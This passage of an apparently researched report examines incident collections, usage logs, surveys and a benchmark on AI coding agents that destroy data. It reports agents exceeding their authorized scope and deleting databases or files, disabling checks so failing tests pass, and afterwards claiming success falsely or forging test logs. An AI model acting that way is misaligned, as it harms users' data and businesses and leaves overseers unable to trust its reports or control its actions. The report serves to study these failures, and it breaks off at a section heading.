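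The claim that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of a reality TV show spread quickly. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, attributed it to Aftonbladet's unnamed sources. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated it as disputed. The summary of Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (2026) gives TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup, but the article's opening paragraph states as fact that an agent deleted the season.

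TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the episodes and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Programme director Mia Lindqvist also blamed a failed backup. The raw footage had survived, so the producers could edit the season again.

A named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources who provided no log, command or agent name. TV4 hasn't published its investigation, though, and Aftonbladet's sources may have known something the channel didn't. Based on what is publicly known, the lost season shouldn't be counted among accidents caused by AI. As in those accidents, however, the mistake did serious damage only because the backup failed.

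## What collections of public incident reports show

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed source they could find, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. They confirmed 168 as first recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources, including the story of the lost Swedish television season. Reports of such accidents are therefore usually right that something happened, but about three in ten get a detail wrong. AI agents did most of the checking, and a victim's account can be mistaken even when it is the most detailed source.

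Individual cases show how an accident can happen but not which kinds recur. Three studies published in 2026 each examined hundreds of reports to investigate this.

### Where the reports come from

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding tools and models. GitHub issues are public posts in which users report bugs and request features. The researchers used votes from three language models to select the issues that concerned safety, which left 789. The first author and two other annotators read those and kept 547 as failures in which an agent did harm during ordinary use. These included harms other than deletion. In one case, an agent set up a $375-a-month cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

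Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public list of software flaws. Only 158 are incidents with confirmed harm, while 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 are weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The damage figures combine incidents and exploits, so they include both accidents and attacks. Zhong and colleagues left out cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, which might exclude the case of Grigorev, who let his agent run `terraform destroy`.

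The third collection covers more than coding. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company write-ups and court records. Each record needs a source the team has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records as of September 5, 2026. The registry separates demonstrated capability, where a researcher showed that something could go wrong, from realized harm, where "a real party suffered real consequences". That wording comes from the registry's public website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

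The two collections probably share some cases. Claude Code is the most common tool in Zhong and colleagues' reports, and every issue that Al Hasan and Biswas cite as an example comes from Claude Code's tracker. Agreement between the two studies may therefore be partly due to the same posts appearing in both.

### How bad the damage was

Al Hasan and Biswas graded each of the 547 failures on a five-point scale. They rated 150 critical (immediate and irreversible harm) and 176 high (severe harm that would take a lot of manual work to repair), together about 60% of the total. The most common consequence was a system that crashed or worked less well, in 411 cases. Users lost data in 170 cases and money in 48.

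Al Hasan and Biswas counted 134 destructive operations, which they define as irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorization. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. By the user's account, this compromised 23 days of work. They also reviewed 185 research papers on the failures of code-writing models, and none dealt with destructive operations.

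In the reports of file damage, agents overwrote or changed files in 44% of cases and deleted them in 39%. The remaining 17% involved leaked secrets. A guardrail that checks only for deletions would miss the largest group. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or stored secrets.

Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, with 23% total losses and 17% partial ones, such as uncommitted Git work. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because a developer who restores a file with one command has little reason to post about it.

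### How many cases of destroyed data the registry holds

Of the registry's 487 records, 184 involve realized harm. Researchers' demonstrations and disclosed vulnerabilities account for 285 records, only five of which involve realized harm, so counting every record as a case of harm would greatly overstate the total.

Kumar and colleagues' published tables do not separate destroyed data or infrastructure from other harm, but they can be used to calculate an upper limit. Of the 184 cases, 87 had no attacker, and in 77 of those the AI system took the harmful action itself, rather than, for example, a person following its advice. The rows of a separate table on generative systems, the class that includes language models, add up to 34 of these accidents. The other 43 involved machines such as self-driving vehicles. The registry therefore holds at most 34 cases in which a language-model agent accidentally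 destroyed data or infrastructure with real consequences. The actual number is probably lower, because the registry's accidents also include agents that published something without being told to.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, reports 65 cases. That is far below the 134 destructive operations in the GitHub study, or the roughly 80 deletions implied by Zhong and colleagues' percentages. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a case, so none of these numbers is a good estimate of how many such accidents have happened.

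The share of harm that is accidental also differs between the collections. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 cases with real-world harm, or 86%. In the most comparable part of the registry, where a generative system acted and did real harm, accidents make up 34 of 81 cases, or 42%. Kumar and colleagues searched threat intelligence and security advisories, which would raise the share of attacks. Neither percentage is much help to a developer deciding whether to prepare for accidents or attacks first.

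### Which tasks go wrong

More than 65% of the failures on GitHub arose while an agent was fixing a bug or doing setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas link 77 destructive operations to bug fixing and 65 to setup. (These add up to more than the total of 134, presumably because some issues count under both tasks.) The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents fit this pattern, since the PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch and the DataTalks.Club agent was moving a website.

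Al Hasan and Biswas found that agents often kept going when they were stuck. They recorded 155 unauthorized modifications during bug fixing and 155 during setup. Both tasks require an agent to change things, and both often involve errors that the agent does not understand.

If developers use agents mostly to fix bugs, most accidents will happen during bug fixing even if it is no riskier than other work. Al Hasan and Biswas accept that they cannot estimate the risk per task, but elsewhere they argue that severe failures cluster in bug fixing and setup "not merely because of them being common tasks". Their evidence is that 65% of bug-fixing failures and 68% of setup failures were rated high or critical. Those shares are only modestly above the 60% for all failures.

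### What agents report afterwards

In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Agents recognized the harm and apologized in 21% of these cases, and in 11% they made false statements, such as invented test results or recovery steps. The agent at Wisp was therefore not unusual in calling an empty database healthy, and users cannot rely on an agent to tell them about an accident.

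Al Hasan and Biswas count false reports more broadly, including those about ordinary work. Their labels describe what the agent wrote, not what it intended. They labelled 86 issues "deception", in which the agent claimed without evidence to have done something, and 53 "fabrication", in which it also forged evidence, such as a log of a test that never ran. A third label covers 50 issues in which the agent presented flawed or unchecked work with unjustified confidence. An issue can carry several labels, so there may be fewer than 189 separate cases.

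Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the file-damage cases where this is known, and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, the user never noticed and someone else, usually a security researcher, reported the problem. Accidental damage that nobody notices is never reported, so the real share of late or missed discoveries must be higher.

### Model, harness or user?

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one per report. The harness contributed to the incident in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user's handling of approvals in 105.

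The most common problem with the model was an action that did not match what the user wanted, in 130 reports. In 76 of these it pursued a different goal altogether, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it understood the task but went too far, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. (These counts overlap.)

In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the model's prompt, because harnesses condense the history of long sessions to save space. A model that follows instructions more reliably would not solve this, since it cannot follow an instruction missing from its prompt. Another 21 reports concern attackers who hid instructions in material the agent read.

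On the harness side, 147 reports involve a guardrail that failed. Agents bypassed some of these guardrails, and other guardrails checked a command's wording but not its effect. In 130 reports, the harness had fixed rules that did not suit the task. Some were loose enough to allow the damage, while others were so strict that users switched the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

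In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for causes mainly in the model's reasoning:

- In 244 failures (45%), the agent put finishing the task ahead of an explicit constraint.
- In 141 (26%), it handled something sensitive, such as a file of passwords, like any other file.
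- In 136 (25%), it acted on a false picture of the system.
- In 134 (24%), it configured a tool or service incorrectly, often without checking the environment.
- In 122 (22%), it took a shortcut, such as disabling the failing code to make an error go away.
- In 105 (19%), it had lost track of the system's real state. One agent trusted notes that were eight days old and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a login feature that already existed.

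Zhong and colleagues put more weight on the harness, while Al Hasan and Biswas put more on the model. Part of this disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their reports. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped six agent frameworks because their issue trackers mostly contained problems with the tools, which removed many of the reports in which a harness was likely at fault. Zhong and colleagues included 83 weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone, and such weaknesses are often flaws in the harness. They also propose a new file system as the remedy, so they had a reason to emphasize problems that better models would not fix. Most of the accidents in the case reports, including the one at PocketOS, had both harness and model causes.

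The causes are also less certain than the damage, because public reports rarely include a full log. Some of Al Hasan and Biswas's evidence is what agents wrote when users confronted them, such as one agent's statement that it "was taking shortcuts". Wisp advises against relying on such explanations.

Wang and colleagues test a suspected cause better by rebuilding the accident offline in two versions that differ only in the hazard blamed in the report. For the Replit accident, they made one project whose automated tests ran on the production database and another whose tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions on the first project and in none of the 15 on the second. This makes sharing the production database with tests a credible cause, though it does not show that Replit's agent was running tests at the time.

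### Six recurring patterns

The table below lists the studies' counts alongside cases of each pattern. Counts out of 290 come from Zhong and colleagues, and counts out of 547 come from Al Hasan and Biswas. One report can count toward several patterns.

| Pattern | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong environment | No such category in either study | Wisp's agent ran a development command on the live database |
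| Wrong scope | 50 of 290 | An agent that should have deleted only its own files deleted all the project's code |
| Borrowed credential | No such category in either study | PocketOS's agent deleted a volume with a token created for managing web domains |
| Misread command | 27 of 290 (incorrect tool use) | An agent trying to delete a file named `~` deleted the user's home directory |
| Ignored or forgotten instruction | 56 of 290; 221 of 547 broke a constraint | Replit's agent deleted data during Lemkin's code freeze |
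| False report afterwards | 86 of 547 (unsupported claims); 53 of 547 (forged evidence) | An agent claimed to have restored a configuration file that it had left changed |

The two patterns without a count are behind several of the worst accidents in the case reports. The PocketOS deletion, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, fits both. These patterns lack counts because of how the researchers sorted the reports. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, asked whether the model chose the wrong goal, scope or tool, and a command that reaches the wrong database could fall under any of these. They also studied only damage to local files, so their collection would not include a database deleted through a hosting company's API.

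The 221 constraint violations that Al Hasan and Biswas counted include cases where the agent only edited code it had been told to leave alone. The count shows that written rules often fail, but not how often such a failure destroys anything.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of reported accidents cannot show how likely an accident is, because people don't file issues about sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 547 confirmed failures are 3.3% of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. Those issues are bug reports and feature requests, so 3.3% is not the failure rate of agent sessions.

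Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw incident count combines three things: how much people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. In simplified form:

`reports = uses × harm per use × share reported`

If users report one accident in ten, a collection of 100 reports represents 1,000 accidents. Those accidents could have happened over a million sessions, a rate of one in every 1,000, or over 100 million sessions, a rate of one in every 100,000.

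Trends in these reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Al Hasan and Biswas's monthly count of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and 182 in August, then fell to 99 in October and was back up to 179 in December. Agents may have become more dangerous that summer, but more people may also have been using them, and publicity about the Replit accident in July may have encouraged others to report their own accidents.

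Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January through November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They conclude that incidents rose as people gave their agents more permissions. That is possible, but growing use of agents could also explain the rise. The GitHub failures had more than doubled by July, so the timing of the rise depends on the data source.

A change in one category relative to the others is somewhat more informative. Labels for forgotten context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 7 in December, although the total was high that month. A general change in use or reporting would not easily explain this drop. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer context windows may be the reason, but they cannot confirm it because the issues do not consistently include the model version.

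Mengesha and colleagues point out that the true amount of harm cannot be lower than what incident databases have already recorded. To estimate a rate, they recommend first defining a precise question, such as how many coding-agent sessions with write access to a live database destroyed data in a given year. The reports give a partial count of accidents, but the number of sessions has to come from elsewhere.

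### Which accidents and tools get reported

News-based databases tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Crane's post about PocketOS was viewed millions of times, while a developer who loses an afternoon's work may tell only a colleague. Companies can also handle accidents internally, and Al Hasan and Biswas expect their public sources to under-represent business use.

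Guardrails that work are even less visible. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the source has no information on how any safeguard performed, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that held. An incident collection can therefore show that a guardrail has failed, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Halamish and Tokarev claim too much when they write that requiring approval for irreversible actions "covers most" of the deletions they found. They did not test this, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that people would have approved many of those actions.

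Claude Code accounts for 97 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, followed by Codex with 61 and Cursor with 37. This ranking does not show which tool is most dangerous, because tools with more users appear more often and tools with busy public trackers are easier to study. Hosted app builders are even harder to compare because neither study set out to cover them.

The counts also depend on how much each source publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would look better in such a list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. In the registry, one security researcher's website supplied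 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding those records raises the share with realized harm from 24% to 31%.

### Models that sort reports about models

Language models did part of the sorting in most of these collections. In the GitHub study, the models discarded more than 15,000 issues before a person read the remaining 789. Al Hasan and Biswas say their filter favors precision over completeness, so it probably missed some real failures, especially poorly described ones. After training, the two additional annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author on test sets of 30 and 39 issues.

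Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand and then had an agent label all 290. They reviewed the agent's output and refined their definitions as they went. People assigned the registry's labels, but the second reviewer could see the first one's decisions, so the review does not measure how often two people would independently agree.

Automated sorting can also produce visible errors, as in the OECD entry on Replit. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude to clean and group 7,246 records before reviewing them by hand. Their text lists 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, but their chart of the same incidents shows 69 and 10.

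## How often it happens, and what individual developers fear

Calculating an incident rate requires counting ordinary use as well as incidents, which several research teams have begun to do. In their data, serious damage is rare per session, but none of them measured how often agents destroy live data.

### What the usage data count

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, 73% as having a human involved in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

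The 0.8% includes irreversible actions that people intended. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually intentional. The figure could also miss accidents, because Claude classified each call in isolation and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data. Wisp's agent labeled its command read-only just before it erased the production database, and a classifier could easily have made the same mistake.

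People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in helps when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. The figures come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

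*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected whole sessions instead of isolated tool calls. The dataset has almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls from developers of more than 700 public code repositories who chose to log their work with coding agents. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and running Git.

An average session therefore had about 110 tool calls. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the average session would include roughly one irreversible action. This is only a rough illustration because the two groups of users differ, but it shows that even a small share of irreversible actions can create many opportunities for a mistake.

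The published analysis of SWE-chat gives no accident rate. Baumann and colleagues rated each session's success and measured how often users objected, but they did not count cases of destroyed data. They read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and mostly found work that the user had cut short or that was unrelated to the request. Other researchers could search the logs for destructive commands.

SWE-chat also casts doubt on Anthropic's reassuring finding that, on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. If agents rarely ask, users have to notice for themselves when something is about to go wrong.

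Cursor reports that its permission checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but only a small share of actions need review, and some of the blocked ones may have been harmless.

### Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, came closest to measuring a rate. They combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had saved in public repositories using another logging tool. A language model searched these sessions for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. It then graded the harm:

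- 90.5% of the episodes cost the developer only effort or trust.
- 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse.
- 0.07%, or 11 episodes, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

Most of the remaining episodes left no visible evidence of whether they had done damage.

Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,870. With so few cases, chance matters a lot, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in 1,050 to one in 3,750. For a developer who runs 500 sessions a year, the chance of at least one such case would be:

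`1 − (1 − 11/20,574)^500 ≈ 0.23`

Not all the cases behind the 23% yearly chance were comparable to losing a production database. In one, an agent published a release without confirmation. In another, an agent downgraded software packages in a model-training environment. Five of the eleven cases affected something outside the project, and counting only those lowers the yearly chance to about 11%.

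Even these numbers are uncertain. When Tang and colleagues checked 100 episodes by hand, the model's severity grade was right in only 64% of them. If the model misgraded one in 1,000 of the milder episodes as the most severe, it would add 16 false cases to that category, more than the total it found there.

The study also misses damage that nobody complained about in the chat. If a developer quietly restores a file or discovers the loss a week later, the log contains no objection. The agent that erased Wisp's database reported that all was well, so that session would probably have looked harmless.

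The sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and many of their projects may have no live customer data. The rate could therefore be quite different for someone running a business on one database. It is safer to conclude that hard-to-reverse damage happens in roughly one in thousands of sessions than to rely on the exact figure.

The rate also describes agents that developers were supervising. Among problems whose outcome appeared in the log, agents fixed 91.5% only after the developer objected and corrected just 3% on their own. Tang and colleagues argue that developers were dealing with mistakes before the damage could spread, and that this will be harder to keep up as agents work for longer on their own. Agents that run in a command-line terminal already give some reason for concern, because when they caused damage, it reached something outside the project in 7.8%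 of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents built into a code editor.

Objections per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of the remaining problems involved an agent breaking an explicit constraint or misreporting its own work.

### What developers say in surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large survey of developers every year. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work:

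| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four kinds of trust and reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, compared with 31% a year earlier. Much of that jump may come from the answers respondents could choose from. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 46% of developers in the 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. Someone who trusts AI only when the output is easy to check counts toward the 87%, but might well have reported distrust when asked about accuracy.

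The most popular answer helps least with destructive operations. A developer can read a new function before using it, but can check the result of a deletion only after the data is gone.

Few developers use AI to run live systems. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Caution probably explains some of this, though many developers also work at companies where somebody else runs production.

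Agents that aren't used for deployment may still have access to live data. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, and Wisp's agent was working in a throwaway copy of the code. A developer could truthfully answer that they never use AI in production even though their agent can reach production systems.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey of 1,100 people in late April, asked about agents more directly. It found that 60% block agents from making system changes without approval and that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Anthropic found that experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, but it counted sessions rather than people, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of the difference.

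Concern fell as agents became more common. The share of people using agents at work rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59%, while the share who strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier fell from 56% to 44%. The share who strongly agreed about accuracy concerns fell from 57% to 47%. People may have grown more comfortable because the tools improved, or because they had not yet had an accident.

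An earlier survey suggests that the fear is older than the best-known accidents. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers' fears about AI "center on losing control". Its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) covers more than 24,500 people surveyed from April to June 2025, before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database in July. However, JetBrains mentions control together with code quality and developers' sense of their own competence, so people may have meant something broader than lost data.

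None of these questions measures how much people fear that an agent will delete their data. The samples are also skewed. Our World in Data notes that anyone can take Stack Overflow's annual survey and that the site promotes it mainly through its own channels, so the respondents are not a random sample of developers. People who build apps with Replit or Lovable but can't program are even less likely to take part, although they are the least able to judge what an agent is about to do.

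### When a control covers less than its user thinks

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes in which users lost control of an AI agent. In each one, the agent did something its user believed it could not or would not do, or a control such as a stop button failed. Yan collected 1,161 public GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and examined 106 of them to find these episodes.

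Yan calls the boundary that a person relies on a "perceived control contract". For example, a user might let an agent work unattended because a rule forbids it to delete branches. That rule could be enforced by code, or it could be a sentence in the prompt that the model may ignore. People often treat both as equally firm. Yan sorted the episodes by how the user's belief differed from what the software did:

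| Kind of gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when Claude Code opened files with one particular tool, so edits made through the shell bypassed them |
| Unseen capability: the user did not know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | The harness gave the model the user's sign-in email address, which then appeared in ten local commits |
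| Soft instruction taken for a hard control | 5 | A user told Gemini CLI to show which old notes it would delete first, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
| Broken hard control: the user understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, then deleted a branch anyway |

In the first example, the agent corrupted a file by writing an invisible character into it. The user noticed days later, after the damaged file had been backed up, so restoring the backup brought the corruption back.

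Of the 30 episodes, 12 caused substantial local damage, two significantly affected a system or its security, and three were critical or irreversible. Not all were destructive. In one, a background feature woke a computer's display 42 times overnight.

In 16 episodes, the user noticed only after the damage had happened. Yan found no report of anyone noticing before the action began, but this is partly because of how the cases were chosen, since a user who stops an agent in time usually has no accident to report.

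Stopping the agent did not always help either. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. It stopped editing, but then ran a Git command to undo its changes without checking whether that would destroy any unsaved work. Users who intervened fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the rest, the user did not try to intervene or the report left the result unclear.

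Yan concludes that most of these failures call for showing what each control covers, and that more reliable controls would not fix them. This fits the case reports well, since Crane did not know what his token could do and Grigorev did not see which state file Terraform was using. But the difference between 17 and three is only approximate. A user whose documented safety rules never load could reasonably call that a broken control. Yan made all the classifications alone and skipped a planned check of their consistency. The sample also favors incidents with detailed reports, and new kinds of failure were still appearing when the search ended.

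A settings page may show a control as active when it does not work, so developers have good reason to test it. For example, asking the agent to delete a worthless branch would have exposed the Gemini CLI problem without risking anything.

### Why a person working alone is more exposed

At Amazon, a change like the one its agent Kiro made normally required a second person's approval. A developer working alone has no second reviewer, and writes the prompt, holds the passwords for the code, database and hosting account, answers the approval prompts, and decides whether the backups are good enough. If that developer wrongly believes that a setting points to the staging database, rechecking the command may not help, because they will still hold the same mistaken belief.

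Backups are easy to neglect for the same reason, since nobody else asks when the last successful restore was. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all lacked a recent backup of their own.

Individual developers also have no operations team to take over when something breaks. Crane had to help his customers rebuild their bookings while trying to get an answer from Railway. Small services often keep all their customers' records in one database, so a single deletion can affect every customer at once.

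More developers may now be in this position. In Stack Overflow's survey, the share of respondents who work in an organization of one rose from 3.9% in 2025 to 10.5% in 2026. Stack Overflow describes this in its summary as growth in freelancing and self-employment, but reports elsewhere that the share of freelancers, contractors and self-employed people stayed about the same. Because people choose whether to take the survey, a different mix of respondents could explain some of the change.

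Working alone has some advantages. A small project has fewer systems to search for old passwords, and its owner can separate staging from production without asking for permission or a budget. Many of the protections large companies use also have cheap versions. For example, one person can export the database to an account that the agent cannot reach.

### Who bears the loss

After an accident, a one-person business may have to pay both to rebuild its own system and for the harm to its customers. Whether it can pass on either cost depends on its contracts with the companies involved and any insurance it has.

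The victims in the case reports seem to have borne much of their losses themselves, although Replit promised Lemkin a refund. After azarapersi lost a live database, Railway's automated support replied that it could not restore data lost through a user's own actions.

That reply shows why it can be hard to hold a vendor responsible. The agent uses the customer's credentials, so the hosting company can treat the agent's commands as the customer's. The agent's maker can point out that the customer switched off the approval prompts or gave the agent too much access. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but each controlled only part of what went wrong.

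Before relying on a builder or host, a developer should check whether its terms limit compensation to the fees paid, and whether they make the customer responsible for backups. An insurance policy that covers claims from customers may not pay to rebuild the policyholder's own database, and one that covers attacks may not cover a command that the policyholder's own agent ran with a valid password. The developer can ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers that last case, and whether it excludes damage caused by AI.

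### Is the fear exaggerated?

The evidence does not support any fear among developers that agents routinely destroy live systems. Nine in ten of the problems that Tang and colleagues found led only to extra work or lost trust. People are more likely to report dramatic accidents publicly. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all got their data back. People also deleted production databases long before they had agents.

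A low average accident rate is less reassuring for an individual developer than for a large company. Suppose accidents destroy one database in 1,000 each year. A company with 1,000 databases can expect to lose about one a year and can plan for it. A developer with a single database will probably lose nothing, but one accident could destroy their whole business. That developer may reasonably take precautions that would seem excessive based on the average loss alone.

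The low rate of damage is also not evidence that caution is unnecessary, because caution helped keep the rate low. Developers in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied kept correcting their agents, and most respondents to Stack Overflow's April survey block unapproved system changes. If developers became less careful because accidents are rare, accidents could become more common.

The risk also varies widely depending on whether a developer's agents can reach production, so an average across both groups is a poor estimate for either.

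Some of the fear is therefore misplaced. News reports about "rogue" agents encourage developers to worry about what the model might do, which they have little control over, but they can check which credentials are on their laptop and whether their backup restores. A developer who has removed the production password and recently restored a copy from a separate account has good reason to worry less. Those who have done neither may be in more danger than the averages suggest, even after hundreds of agent sessions without an accident.

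## Experiments on whether agents stay within the request

Researchers can use session logs to measure how often agents cause damage, but sessions differ in task, project and user, so it is hard to tell why some end in damage and others don't. In an experiment, they can give many agents the same harmless task on a disposable system and change one thing at a time. Several teams did this in 2026. In most of their tests, agents overstepped in 10% to 45% of runs, hundreds of times the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in the session logs. Much of that gap comes from how the researchers chose tasks and defined failure.

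### Five hundred tasks with a trap

In May 2026, Qu and colleagues published a benchmark of 500 scenarios. They call an agent's action "overeager" if the user didn't authorize it and it changes something or reads something sensitive. In each scenario, the agent can complete the task without overeager actions, but it also has the opportunity to take them. The researchers ran about 7,500 sessions on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

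In one of these scenarios, the agent is asked to tidy a folder of five files, including the only copy of the production credentials. A program records the agent's commands and compares the folder before and after. Deleting the credentials triggers a trap with the highest severity rating. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files when given a short version of the request. A benchmark that checked only whether the trash was gone would have scored this run as a success. Qu and colleagues score completion and overstepping separately, so they count the run as overeager.

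The scenarios are variations on 101 handwritten ones. A variation was kept only if a scripted reckless agent triggered more traps in it than a scripted cautious agent did. Every scenario therefore gives the agent a chance to overstep, which most everyday tasks may not.

The share of overeager runs depended heavily on the product:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
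|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands went beyond the request in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, and the other three products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so its lower rate did not come from doing less work.

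Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. But they ran all four products with confirmation prompts switched off, so those prompts cannot have stopped anything. Something else about OpenHands, perhaps its standing instructions, must explain at least part of the difference.

OpenHands also looks less safe on deletion. In a repeat of the benchmark with newly generated scenarios, it overstepped in 20% of its runs on cleanup tasks, compared with 8% for Claude Code, 9% for Codex CLI and 36% for Gemini CLI. OpenHands was also the product that deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete". On a separate group of data-destruction tasks, neither OpenHands nor Claude Code overstepped, while Gemini CLI did in 12.8% of runs. Each group has only 25 scenarios, and the mix of models differed between products, so the rankings are uncertain. Even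 so, the overall rates are a poor guide to which product is least likely to delete something, because many of the benchmark's 24 kinds of overstepping destroy nothing, such as disabling a login check to make a failing test pass.

### Spelling out the limits

For 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt, identical except that one had a "Scope of consent" passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the passage raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% (from 0 to 13 of 76 runs) with GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

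The short passage in the prompt had a much smaller effect in the main benchmark, where four other features of the scenarios also varied, so this result may overstate how close the passage comes to a complete solution. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs when the prompt set no limits and in 11.8% when it named what was out of scope. Chance could easily explain a difference of 2.6 points. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot set, and their results also varied considerably when repeated. Two runs of the version without the passage, both with MiniMax-M2.7, gave rates of 21.1% and 6.6%.

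The comparison is more useful as a warning about benchmarks. If researchers list the limits in the prompt, they may be testing whether an agent can follow a list, and few users write such a list.

### How reliable the scoring is

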